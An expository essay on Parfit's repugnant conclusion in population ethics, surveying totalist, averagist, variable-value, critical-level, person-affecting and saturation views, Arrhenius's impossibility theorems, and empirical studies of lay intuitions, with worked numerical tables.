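# Philosophers on Parfit's repugnant conclusion and what it implies for population size

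## What is the repugnant conclusion, and which theories imply it?

The repugnant conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will live and who they will be. The claim is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named it and gave it its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hardly anyone likes it on first hearing, but it follows from the ordinary thought that an outcome is better the more it contains of whatever makes lives good. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) observe in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that theories which avoid it have tended to imply something else that is very hard to accept. They add that the problem arises for any moral theory that gives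 people's welfare some weight, not just for utilitarianism.

### Comparing outcomes that contain different people

Most moral reasoning about outcomes assumes a fixed set of people and asks who gains and who loses, but many choices also affect who will exist. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology* (2017), mentions deciding whether to have another child, dividing life-saving resources between the old and the young (who may go on to have children), and preventing climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain.

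Parfit's example is a community that decides to use up its natural resources. For two centuries the quality of life is slightly higher than it would have been under conservation, and for many centuries afterwards it is much lower. But the decision changes who marries whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two none of the people alive would have been born under conservation. These later generations have lives worth living, so the policy is not worse for any of them, yet most people think there is a reason against it. The difficulty of saying what that reason is is what Parfit called the non-identity problem.

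Ranking such outcomes requires a population axiology, which ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in how many people, and which people, ever live. The count covers all of history, not just the people alive on some date. Greaves argues that almost every kind of ethical theory needs a population axiology. Someone who thinks rights limit what may be done for the sake of the overall good still has to say what the overall good is.

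The ranking depends on each person's wellbeing level, a number for how good their whole life is for them. Zero marks a neutral life, which Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, explain as one that is no better and no worse for the person who lives it than having no experiences at all. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below it are not. A life barely worth living is only slightly above zero.

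### Parfit's statement and the search for Theory X

The repugnant conclusion, which Parfit states on page 388 of his book, is that for any population of ten billion or more people who all live very well, one can imagine a far larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living". He calls the first population A and the second Z. A life in Z might contain ecstasies that just make up for its agonies, but he asks the reader to imagine a uniformly poor life with very little happiness in it. The total happiness in Z can still be enormous, just as a big enough heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each holds more milk than a few full ones.

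Parfit thought the conclusion repugnant in itself, and he rejected some ways of explaining the reaction away. He argued that injustice does not explain it, because we can imagine a history in which every life is like those in Z and nobody is worse off than anybody else. He also thought it did not matter that limited resources would prevent anyone from choosing between A and Z in practice, because we can easily understand the case by imagining a single life barely worth living, and then a great many of them.

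Parfit therefore looked for Theory X, his name for a theory that would solve the non-identity problem, avoid the repugnant conclusion, and have acceptable implications everywhere else. He tried limiting the value of quantity, so that once some billions of people are living well, further good lives in the same period add nothing. He would not put a matching limit on the badness of suffering, since one more life of agony seems just as bad however many others there are. Suppose that one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, while nearly everyone else lives far better than most people do now. His two claims together imply that the outcome is very bad if enough of these people live in the same century, because the bad lives keep adding up after further good ones stop counting, but very good if the same lives are spread over many centuries. Parfit called this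 the absurd conclusion and could not believe it. He finished the book without finding Theory X, though he thought others might find it if they tried.

### One example, four formulas

Suppose population A has 10 billion people at wellbeing level 100, and population Z has 2 trillion people at level 1. The table shows each population's score under four theories, where *n* is the number of people and *w* is their average wellbeing. Scores can be compared only within a row.

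| Theory | Value of a population | A | Z | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | *n* × *w* | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion | Z |
| Averagism | *w* | 100 | 1 | A |
| Variable-value view | *w* × *g*(*n*) | 500 billion | about 10 billion | A |
| Critical-level view, level 5 | *n* × (*w* − 5) | 950 billion | −8,000 billion | A |

In the third row, *g* is a function that grows with the population but levels off towards a cap. The figures use *g*(*n*) = *C* × *n* ÷ (*n* + *C*), with the cap *C* set at 10 billion, though many other functions would work.

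Totalism, the view that the outcome with more total wellbeing is better, implies the repugnant conclusion outright. It does so whatever the particular numbers. If the people in A were at level 1,000, Z would need more than 10 trillion people instead of more than 1 trillion, but some number is always large enough. Totalism's ranking does depend on where the zero is set. If lives at level 1 turned out to be merely neutral, every level would drop by one point, giving A a total of 990 billion and Z a total of zero. Averagism's ranking doesn't depend on the zero, because subtracting a point from everybody leaves the order of the averages unchanged.

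### The price of averagism

Averagism, on which the outcome with higher average wellbeing is better, ranks A above Z, as most people do. It does so by giving no weight to the number of people. Parfit used the term "mere addition" for adding people whose lives are worth living without changing anyone else's wellbeing. Averagism implies that a mere addition makes things worse whenever the added people's wellbeing is below the average. Greaves finds this at least puzzling, because the extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive, and they hurt nobody.

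Averagism has an odder consequence, shown by an argument of James Hudson's that Sider (1991) retells in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* Someone creates a hermit, a person with a life worth living who never meets anyone. If averagism is right, whether this makes the world better depends on whether the hermit raises or lowers the average well-being across all history, and so partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which is hard to take seriously.

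Averagism has a still worse implication, which Arrhenius (2000) called the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. This is the conclusion that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good lives. If ten people are at level 100, adding one person at minus 10, whose life is not worth living, lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at plus 2 lowers it to 51. Averagism therefore ranks the first addition above the second.

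### Variable-value views

A natural response is to compromise between totalism and averagism. Thomas Hurka proposed in 1983 that people might be a little like members of an endangered species, each counting for more when few are left. On a variable-value view, extra lives of a given quality add less and less value as the population grows, so the view resembles totalism for small populations and averagism for large ones. Z's value can never reach A's because it cannot exceed the cap times the level of a life in Z. In the example, that ceiling is 10 billion, compared with 500 billion for A.

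The view shares averagism's faults as well as its virtues. With the function used in the table, adding a life to A improves the outcome only if that life's level is above 50, whereas in a population of ten people at level 100, adding practically any life worth living would be an improvement. The view also implies the sadistic conclusion, that adding a bad life can be better than adding good ones. Adding one person at minus 10 to A lowers its value by about 30 points, while adding two people at plus 2 lowers it by about 48.

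A variable-value view must also specify where its cap lies. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) start from the modest requirement that adding a person whose life is excellent by present standards, such as a professor in a developed country, should not make the world worse. They also assume that humanity's future will be long and prosperous, so that average wellbeing over all of history will be higher than the average so far. A variable-value view can then meet the requirement only if extra lives keep much of their value at very large population sizes, which again allows populations like Z to rank above smaller, happier ones.

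The same function illustrates how. Suppose a trillion people live over the whole of history at an average of 200, and the professor is at 100. Her life counts as a loss unless the cap is at least 1 trillion. But with that cap, A is worth about 990 billion, and any population of more than 100 trillion people at level 1 is worth more. The repugnant conclusion in its general form still fails, since there are happier populations that no Z can match. Spears and Stefánsson reply that anyone who rejects totalism over the general claim ought to find these instances just as repugnant. That seems right, at least for people who objected to trading excellent lives for drab ones at all, and it removes much of what made the compromise attractive.

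### Critical levels

A critical-level view adds up everyone's welfare, as totalism does, but subtracts a fixed amount for each person, so a new life adds value only if its welfare is above that amount. In the example the amount is 5, so each life in Z counts as minus 4, and adding more such lives makes Z worse.

Because of the same subtraction, lives between 0 and 5 count against the outcome even though they are good for the people who live them. Adding one person at minus 10 counts as minus 15, while adding ten people at plus 2 counts as ten times minus 3, or minus 30. So on this view it is better to add the one miserable person than the ten whose lives are worth living, which is the sadistic conclusion again.

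How bad this is depends on where the critical level lies, and Greaves describes the choice as a dilemma. If the level is 5, each person at level 6 adds one point, so a little over 950 billion such people would be better than A. If life at level 6 is still rather bleak, this is little better than the original conclusion. If the level is 60, replacing A with a vast number of people at 61 may seem quite acceptable, because their lives are decent. But adding ten people at level 50 then counts as minus 100, while adding one person at minus 30 counts as minus 90. The theory therefore implies that it is better to add a life of serious suffering than ten fairly good ones. Parfit had found much the same trade-off when he considered a "valueless level", below which additional lives would add nothing.

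Bossert and colleagues report that a critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if the critical level is positive, and avoids the sadistic conclusion if and only if it is zero, so no critical level avoids both. Their own theorem extends this result to a much wider family of theories, which includes variable-value views and allows the reference point to differ from zero. The theorem also requires the limit property, which roughly means that any inequality in the original group stops affecting the assessment as the total population becomes large. Any theory in the family that has this property and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one.

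### Sider's geometrism

One theory in the family avoids both, and it is an example of what the limit property excludes. Sider constructed this theory, which he called geometrism, as a counterexample to Hudson's claim that the hermit argument would defeat every compromise between totalism and averagism. Geometrism ranks everyone with a positive wellbeing level from best off to worst off. It counts the first person's level in full, divides the second person's by some number *r* greater than 1, the third person's by *r*², and so on. It does the same for people below zero, starting with the worst off, and adds up all the results.

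The weights shrink geometrically, so a population of people all at level *k* is never worth more than *k* ÷ (1 − 1/*r*). With *r* at 1.1, Z's value stays below 11 however many people it contains, while A's is about 1,100. Mere additions always raise a population's value. A newcomer with a good life moves everyone worse off down one place in the line, but each existing place then has someone at least as well off as its previous occupant, and the line gains one place at the end.

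The trouble is that the better off get the heavier weights. Greaves gives the case of Jim at welfare level 100 and Bob at level 20. With *r* at 1.1, their combined value is about 118. Moving 40 points from Jim to Bob puts both at 60 and lowers the value to about 115. Even if both end up at 61, which is more equal and also a larger total, the value is only about 116. Plenty of utilitarians are indifferent to equality as such, but, as Greaves remarks, nobody normally thinks that taking from the worse off to give to the better off is good in itself. Sider himself declined to endorse geometrism because of its results for distributive justice. He also noted that a version of the hermit argument with two hermits still applies to it, since the welfare of the Egyptians affects how much each hermit counts relative to the other.

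*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that a class of principles can avoid both conclusions while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. A theory can avoid both and still be unacceptable, as geometrism shows.

### Neutrality about new people

All the theories so far treat a new life as something that adds to or subtracts from the value of the world. Person-affecting views start elsewhere. They tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, and often treat creating a happy person as neutral. Jan Narveson put the idea in a much-quoted line of 1973: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If that is right, the 2 trillion lives in Z are no reason to want Z, and the repugnant conclusion never gets started. (Many who like the idea make an exception for lives of unrelieved suffering, which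 they think it bad to create.)

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares the intuition that adding a person is neutral, but argues that we must reject it, at least as a claim about goodness. Suppose that adding a person is always exactly as good as not adding her. Then a world with an extra person at wellbeing level 5 is as good as the world without her, and so is a world with the same extra person at level 100. The two larger worlds must therefore be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the second is far better for the extra person and worse for no one. So at most one wellbeing level can be neutral in this sense, whereas the intuition was supposed to cover a wide range of ordinary lives.

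One could fall back on the claim that the larger and smaller worlds are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out harms. If a world contains a man at level 80, adding a woman at level 20, inside the neutral range, by hypothesis does not make it worse. Lowering the man to 60 and raising the woman to 70 then improves the world, since she gains much more than he loses and the two end up closer together. The final world is therefore not worse than the first. Yet compared with the first, it contains a harm to the man and a supposedly neutral addition, which together ought to be bad. The implications are alarming on a large scale. Global warming will kill great numbers of people and also change who is born and how many, so its overall effect might count as incommensurable rather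 than bad.

Broome allows that the intuition of neutrality could be right about what people are obliged to do, since a couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless even if a child would have made the world better. A reply, *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), argues that the intuition, correctly interpreted, can also be right about value.

Other person-affecting theories have more obvious problems. Some count only the interests of people who exist now, or who will exist whatever one chooses. Others minimise harm, measured by how far each person falls short of the best life open to them. If nobody in A would exist in Z, nobody in either population could have had a better life, so a simple harm-minimising theory ranks the two equally. The most sweeping proposal treats any two outcomes with different populations as incomparable. It avoids the conclusion that Z is better than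 A, but it also implies that A is not better than Z. Greaves tests it on two possible future populations with no members in common, one in which everyone's life is blissful and one in which everyone's life is hellish. The blissful population is obviously better, and a theory that doesn't imply this is too weak.

Greaves concludes that choosing a population axiology appears to be a matter of deciding "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". Totalists give up the intuition about Z. Averagists and defenders of critical levels accept that adding good lives can make the world worse, and those who want to stay neutral about adding people give up comparisons that look obvious. Impossibility theorems, including Arrhenius's, show that for several lists of attractive conditions, no theory can satisfy every condition on the list, so Greaves does not blame the trade-off on a lack of ingenuity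 among those looking for Theory X.

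## Can the repugnant conclusion be avoided at an acceptable cost?

The case that every way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires giving up something else plausible starts with Parfit's mere addition paradox. Philosophers later proved theorems that made the argument rigorous and replaced its more doubtful premises.

### Parfit's mere addition paradox

Population A has 10 billion people at welfare level 100. Population A+ has the same people at the same level, plus 10 billion others at level 50 who have no contact with them. The extra people have lives worth living and hurt nobody, so it is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A. In population B, the 20 billion people of A+ are all at level 80. The average is higher than in A+ (80 instead of 75) and there is no inequality, so B seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A.

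Many people could accept that, since a life at level 80 is still good. But the same argument applies starting from B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's level by a fifth, and after twenty rounds there are about 10,000 trillion people at a level just above 1.

Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lists four claims that cannot all be true: (1) mere addition does not make an outcome worse; (2) of two populations of the same size, one with higher average welfare and more equality is better; (3) betterness is transitive; and (4) a smaller population of very good lives is better than a vast population of poor lives. Parfit found all four plausible and so called the conflict a paradox, whereas Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö treat the same reasoning as a proof of the repugnant conclusion.

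### Arrhenius's second theorem

Gustaf Arrhenius turned reasoning of this kind into six impossibility theorems. His own proofs are long, but Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, proves the second theorem in three lines, using three conditions and transitivity.

Dominance Addition requires that if everyone in a population becomes better off, and some people with lives worth living join them, the result is at least as good as the original. Inequality Aversion applies to any three welfare levels, high, middle and low. However many people are at the high level, there must be some number of people at the low level such that having everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good. Egalitarian Dominance requires that if two populations are the same size, and everyone within each has the same welfare, the population with the higher welfare level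 is better.

| Population | Total wellbeing | Comparison with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | |
| 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 billion | At least as good, by Dominance Addition |
| 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 billion | At least as good, by Inequality Aversion |
| 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 billion | Better, by Egalitarian Dominance |

By transitivity, a population of 1,000 billion people at level 3 is better than one of 10 billion at level 100. The same steps work for any starting population, so if a life at level 3 is barely worth living, the repugnant conclusion follows.

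A utilitarian would choose the figure of 990 billion, because each person who falls from 101 to 2 loses 99 points and each person who rises from 1 to 2 gains one. But the theorem does not depend on utilitarian sums. Someone who gives large losses much more weight might ask for a million beneficiaries per loser, and the proof would still work with 10 million billion people at level 1. Anyone who blocks the proof by rejecting this condition has to hold that no number of beneficiaries would ever be enough, as Sider's geometrism implies. Averagism, critical-level views and variable-value views violate Dominance Addition instead.

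Falling from 101 to 2 is a terrible loss, and some people will doubt that tiny gains could make up for it. Arrhenius therefore derives Inequality Aversion from a weaker-looking condition, Non-Elitism, which says that if one person loses slightly, raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level makes up for the loss. Suppose ten are always enough. One person drops from 101 to 100 while ten rise from 1 to 100. Then those eleven drop to 99 while 110 others rise from 1 to 99, and the group grows elevenfold at every step. After 99 steps everyone is at level 2 and the group has a huge but finite number of members, about 10¹⁰³.

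The derivation assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two wellbeing levels, an assumption philosophers call finite fine-grainedness. Thomas suggests thinking of one step as the benefit of eating a single gram of chocolate.

### The very repugnant conclusion and the sixth theorem

A theorem that assumes the repugnant conclusion is false will not trouble people who accept it. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore assumes only that the very repugnant conclusion is false. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, those terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives. Someone can accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one, perhaps because they think suffering has more moral weight than happiness. Totalism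 implies both, since enough small positive numbers will outweigh any negative total.

Arrhenius's fifth theorem already led to the very repugnant conclusion through Dominance Addition. The argument starts with any number of people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them to 102 and adds a vast number of people at 1. The second lowers any number of the newcomers to a life of torment and raises enough of the others from 1 to 102 to compensate. The third lowers everyone at 102 to 3 and raises the remaining newcomers from 1 to 3. Each change was supposed to be at least as good as leaving things alone, but the final population consists of tormented people and people with lives barely worth living.

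Arrhenius considered the addition principle the controversial part, and his sixth theorem does without it. No population axiology, he argues, can satisfy these five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance, here in a form that lets the worse population be unequal, provided everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the better one.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: raising some sufficient number of people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for lowering one person slightly, whatever that person's level.
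- Non-Elitism, as above.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding good lives, however many, is at least as good as adding those.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there are some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of lives barely worth living.

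Weak Non-Sadism replaces the mere addition principle. It allows that adding good lives can make the world worse, as long as some amount of added suffering would be at least as bad. The last condition rules out the very repugnant conclusion.

Thomas found and repaired a flaw in the proof. Arrhenius needed a single background population for which the repugnant result holds however many terrible lives there are and however terrible they are, but his steps do not establish one. The background must contain enough excellent lives to make up for the terrible ones, and the number needed depends on the terrible lives in question. Thomas proves the version in which the background population may vary with them. The repaired theorem therefore rules out slightly fewer theories, because it covers only those on which one fixed group of terrible lives would satisfy the last condition for every background.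 Thomas thinks the corrected conclusion is "not much less" repugnant, which seems right.

Arrhenius observes that all the impossibility results in this field include a condition that excludes the repugnant conclusion. Greaves adds that totalism meets all the other conditions. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives, including the very repugnant conclusion, can therefore accept all the other conditions without contradiction. Everyone else must give up at least one of those conditions or an assumption behind the proofs.

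### Denying the small steps

One assumption behind the proofs is that a series of small steps can connect a very good life to a barely good one. In Roger Crisp's example, a soul can choose between the life of the composer Haydn and the life of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If they are right, no series of small steps leads from the oyster's life to one as good as Haydn's.

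A lexical view makes this precise. It gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as bodily pleasure, and compares the second numbers only when the first are equal. Suppose each life in A is (5, 0) and each life in Z is (0, 1). Then 10 billion people in A have a total of (50 billion, 0), while the first number in Z's total is zero however many people it contains, so A is always better on this view. Thomas, in later work, and Erik Carlson have pointed out that this view satisfies all five conditions of the sixth theorem, as long as a "slight" difference never involves a higher good. It violates Inequality Aversion, but that condition loses its appeal when it requires turning any number of Haydns into oysters so that other oysters can live a year longer.

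Arrhenius argued that his theorem holds whether wellbeing levels come in discrete steps or form a continuum, because one can always pick a fine-grained finite series from a continuum. This argument does not apply if wellbeing levels are ordered lexically, because any series from an oyster's level to Haydn's then contains a jump.

The problem returns when choices involve risk. Perhaps no number of people enjoying slightly more pleasure could make up for one person losing all autonomy, but it is much harder to say the same of a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ increase in the chance of that loss. If enough small benefits to others can make up for that increase, enough further benefits can make up for the next one, and after 10¹⁰⁰ such trades the loss is certain. Amended theorems based on this idea show that no ranking of risky options can satisfy the corresponding conditions, even if wellbeing has gaps. A lexical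 theorist who ranks gambles by their expected higher goods can refuse the first trade, but must then accept that a practically non-existent risk to one person outweighs pleasures for any number of others. This is hard to accept, since every real choice involves some risk.

Lexical views are less intuitive when applied to bad lives. Baker (2024) uses the term "negative repugnant conclusion" for the claim that for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. A lexical view can deny this only by drawing a line somewhere between hellish and barely bad lives. Suppose a series of lives containing nothing but pain runs from years of agony down to one second of faint discomfort, with each life slightly shorter or milder than the one before. It is difficult to believe that at some point in the series, a large number of hellish lives becomes worse than any number of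 lives that are only marginally less hellish.

### Denying mere addition

One could reject mere addition by holding that adding people with mediocre lives to a flourishing world can make it worse. Parfit's argument would then fail at its first step. But Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, find that the two conditions are equivalent among plausible orderings, so those who reject mere addition should expect their view to imply that adding miserable people is sometimes better than adding happy ones. Bossert and colleagues show that variable-value principles with the limit property cannot both satisfy mere addition and avoid the repugnant conclusion.

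Weak Non-Sadism was meant to rule out this response, but critics of mere addition have a reason to reject that principle too. Suppose we add any fixed group of tormented people to a population of excellent lives so large that trillions of people flourish for each one tormented. The result might well be better than Z. These critics also believe that adding enough barely good lives to the same excellent population would make it worse than Z. If both judgments are right, adding the barely good lives is worse than adding the tormented ones, and Weak Non-Sadism is false. The sixth theorem gives these critics no independent reason to change their minds.

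A newer theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, avoids this reply. It requires only that some large population of terrible lives be worse than any population of good lives when each exists alone, which is plausible whatever one thinks about adding people. But it uses a stronger condition against repugnance, on which adding some number of excellent lives must be better than adding enough terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones, whoever else exists. Given Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority and small steps between welfare levels, no axiology can satisfy both conditions. The proof assumes only that betterness never runs in a circle, which is weaker than full transitivity.

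Averagism avoids the repugnant conclusion when no one else exists, but not always when other people do. Suppose that 1,000 people already exist at a welfare level of minus 10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about minus 9, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to nearly plus 1, so averagism favours adding the million. One can still reject mere addition and insist that A is better than Z in an otherwise empty world. But it seems odd to care so much about that verdict if the existence of some unaffected people elsewhere can reverse it.

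Those who reject mere addition usually say that extra lives can make the world worse without being bad for anyone. Francis (2023) challenges them in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, starting from what is good for individuals. He argues that very minimal principles of prudence, together with Pareto principles (an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one), imply a version of the repugnant conclusion.

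### Imprecise comparisons

Parfit returned to the problem in a 2016 article, suggesting that comparisons between very different populations are often imprecise. For example, a novelist may be neither better nor worse at their work than a scientist is at theirs, and the same may be true of a slightly more gifted novelist. When comparisons are imprecise, "not worse than" need not hold across a chain of them. B may be not worse than A, C not worse than B, and so on down to Z, even though Z is worse than A.

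That stops the repeated version of the paradox, but the second theorem reaches Z in a single round. Thomas notes that the theorem also works with a weaker Dominance Addition, on which the original population is not better than the enlarged one. Suppose that 10 billion people at 100 are better than 1,000 billion at 3. The other two conditions then imply that they are also better than the population with 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1, which the weaker condition rules out.

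To keep A better than Z, the defender of imprecision must therefore find imprecision in Inequality Aversion, and so at some step in Non-Elitism. There must be a case in which one well-off person's small loss is imprecisely comparable with larger gains to any number of people who are worse off. Imprecision seems much less likely in such a case, where both outcomes contain the same people, than between populations of very different sizes. A more modest position is that A and Z are imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better. This avoids the repugnant conclusion and is consistent with the weaker theorem, but most people who recoil from Z think it is worse than A, not imprecisely comparable with it.

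### Sakamoto's orderings

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, the economist Norihito Sakamoto constructs orderings that avoid both conclusions while respecting equality, continuity and the Pareto principle. In a simple case of his first ordering, a population's value is the sum of two parts. One rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds a cap. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's levels), or zero if anyone's wellbeing is zero or negative.

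With a cap of 10, A is worth at least 100 and Z at level 1 cannot exceed 11, so A's ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. But adding one person with a neutral life to A lowers the geometric mean from 100 to zero and A's value to below 10, which makes a large enough Z better. The ordering also violates Dominance Addition, because the geometric mean is only about 1.05 in the population with 10 billion people at 101 and 990 billion at 1.

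Sakamoto's second ordering gives up continuity. It ranks populations first by their lives below zero and uses good lives only to break ties, so one very slightly bad life outweighs any amount of happiness. He describes the results as "not reasonable but unacceptable" and then proves new impossibility theorems. One shows that an ordering must imply either the weak repugnant conclusion or a weak form of the sadistic conclusion if it is continuous, respects the Pareto principle, favours equality to a minimal degree and treats at least one possible addition as neutral. The weak repugnant conclusion is that there is some fixed level of wellbeing at which enough people would be better than any population, however well off. The weak sadistic conclusion is that adding the worse of two groups is sometimes better than adding the better one.

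### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View* (April 2026), a Forethought draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, changes which features of a world count towards its value. It starts by comparing two worlds with equally large populations. In the first, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In the second, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Nearly all standard theories rank the second world higher, because total and average wellbeing are higher and there is no inequality, but MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

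On his view, each experience adds value to its own type and to similar types, and each further instance of a type adds less. The draft gives a toy model with nine types arranged in a square, in which *x* units of wellbeing at one type are worth *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), so the first unit adds a half and the second a sixth. No world can be worth more than 9, and a world of copies cannot be worth more than 6. Barely positive experiences all belong to the central type and affect no other, so a world containing only those experiences is worth less than 1, however large it is.

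This lets MacAskill keep restricted forms of the premises in Parfit's paradox. Raising everyone's wellbeing and adding good lives is an improvement if the original people's types stay the same. Raising average wellbeing and making it more equal is also an improvement if everyone's type stays the same. But the move to Z cannot keep the types the same, since some experiences, such as creative insight and appreciation of the sublime, plausibly have no barely positive form.

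The view depends heavily on the claim that barely positive experiences cover only a small part of the range. MacAskill offers some independent support for this claim, but he also says that the repugnance of the repugnant conclusion is a reason to build the theory this way. A critic may fairly reply that the theory's structure then assumes what it was supposed to explain. The version he prefers also implies a form of the repugnant conclusion in which people in Z have great joys and great sufferings that almost cancel out, though he does not find that form repugnant. The view escapes the sixth theorem by violating General Non-Extreme Priority, because when a world is close to its maximum value, even a huge number of improved lives adds almost nothing.

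In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill answers Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that anyone who thinks art or nature has value in itself must also allow that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. He adds that most of us would rather have a life of many wonderful experiences than one perfect moment repeated for ever, even though some moments would then be less good than they could have been. If the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, he argues, the same should hold across lives. This analogy is questionable because a person who chooses a varied life gets to enjoy the variety, and the varied world has no such person unless one takes quite literally the idea that we are all living one life.

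The view's worst problem concerns very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough of it, adding more barely lowers a world's value. Suppose that the toy model contains a million units of suffering at each of the nine types and no happiness. Doubling the suffering lowers the world's value by about 0.0000045, while adding one experience at level 0.001 raises it by almost 0.001, so doing both counts as a considerable improvement. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. He could let suffering add up without limit, as Parfit did, but then a world with any number of blissful lives would be worse than a world of immense suffering if it also contained enough barely bad lives. A minuscule chance of enough additional suffering would also outweigh an almost certain utopia. He leans towards letting suffering saturate only at astronomical quantities, which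 makes the bad cases very rare but does not remove them. He regards this problem as the strongest argument against his view.

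## Must a theory of population avoid the repugnant conclusion?

The impossibility theorems show what a theory must give up to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they do not show that a theory has to avoid it. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, published in *Utilitas*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter too and may prove decisive.

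The signers reject treating avoidance of the repugnant conclusion as a test that every theory must pass. They take no position on whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid the conclusion, so a signer could still count it heavily against totalism. They neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion or totalism, and they support no population policy. Arrhenius's sixth theorem assumes only that the very repugnant conclusion is false, and the statement does not cover that conclusion. Someone could therefore accept all three claims and still find the sixth theorem troubling.

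The signers also disagree about why the claims are true. Each accepts at least one argument in the statement, and some reject others. Some distrust the intuition that Z is worse than A, or think the theorems prove that Z is better. Others doubt that "worth living" has a meaning of its own, in which case nobody can say whether the conclusion is true. A person-affecting theorist may rank Z at least as high as A if nobody in Z could have had a better life, though Parfit's conclusion makes the stronger claim that Z is better. Others think the theories will agree in practice. These arguments cannot all be right, since no theorem can prove a claim that has no definite meaning. The number of signatures therefore matters less than whether any of the arguments works.

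### Doubts about the intuition

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) suggests four ways our judgment about A and Z might go wrong. We may be asking ourselves which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people live there. We cannot picture large numbers, so a billion years of pleasure sounds hardly more attractive than a million. We are also bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, we can easily mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one, because judging any realistic life means weighing many goods and bads.

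The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2020), one of the 29 signers, argues in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* that people who imagine themselves in the two worlds should remember that anyone who would exist in Z would be very unlikely to exist in A. With 10 billion people in A and 2 trillion in Z, the choice might be between a 1 in 200 chance of a life at level 100 and the certainty of a life at level 1. The first option averages only 0.5, half as much as the second. But this calculation counts never existing as zero, and many opponents of totalism deny that non-existence has any level.

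Tännsjö also suspects that ordinary lives are not far above zero. In *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living* (2004), Ryberg argues that even a privileged life consists largely of neutral periods and a mixture of good and bad experiences that nearly cancel out. He says we think our lives are better than that because of selective memory, an evolved drive to survive, and preferences that adapt to what we have. If he is right, the people in Z live much as comfortable people do today, and Z seems less bleak. But then lives noticeably worse than those of comfortable people are probably not worth living. Tännsjö is willing to consider that possibility, but many people will find it harder to believe than the claim that A is better than Z.

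In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied the views of people without philosophical training in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one experiment, 213 Americans compared 1,000 people at level 100 with larger populations at lower levels, on a scale where 100 was the greatest bliss imaginable and 0 was neutral. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think hard. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with anything above 4 favouring the larger population.

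| Larger population | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Caviola and colleagues found that participants accepted slightly lower wellbeing in exchange for a much larger population. But participants preferred 1,000 people at wellbeing level 100 to a billion at level 50, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much total wellbeing. The experiment did not include a population like Z, whose lives are barely worth living, but Caviola and colleagues reasonably infer that most people would also prefer A to Z.

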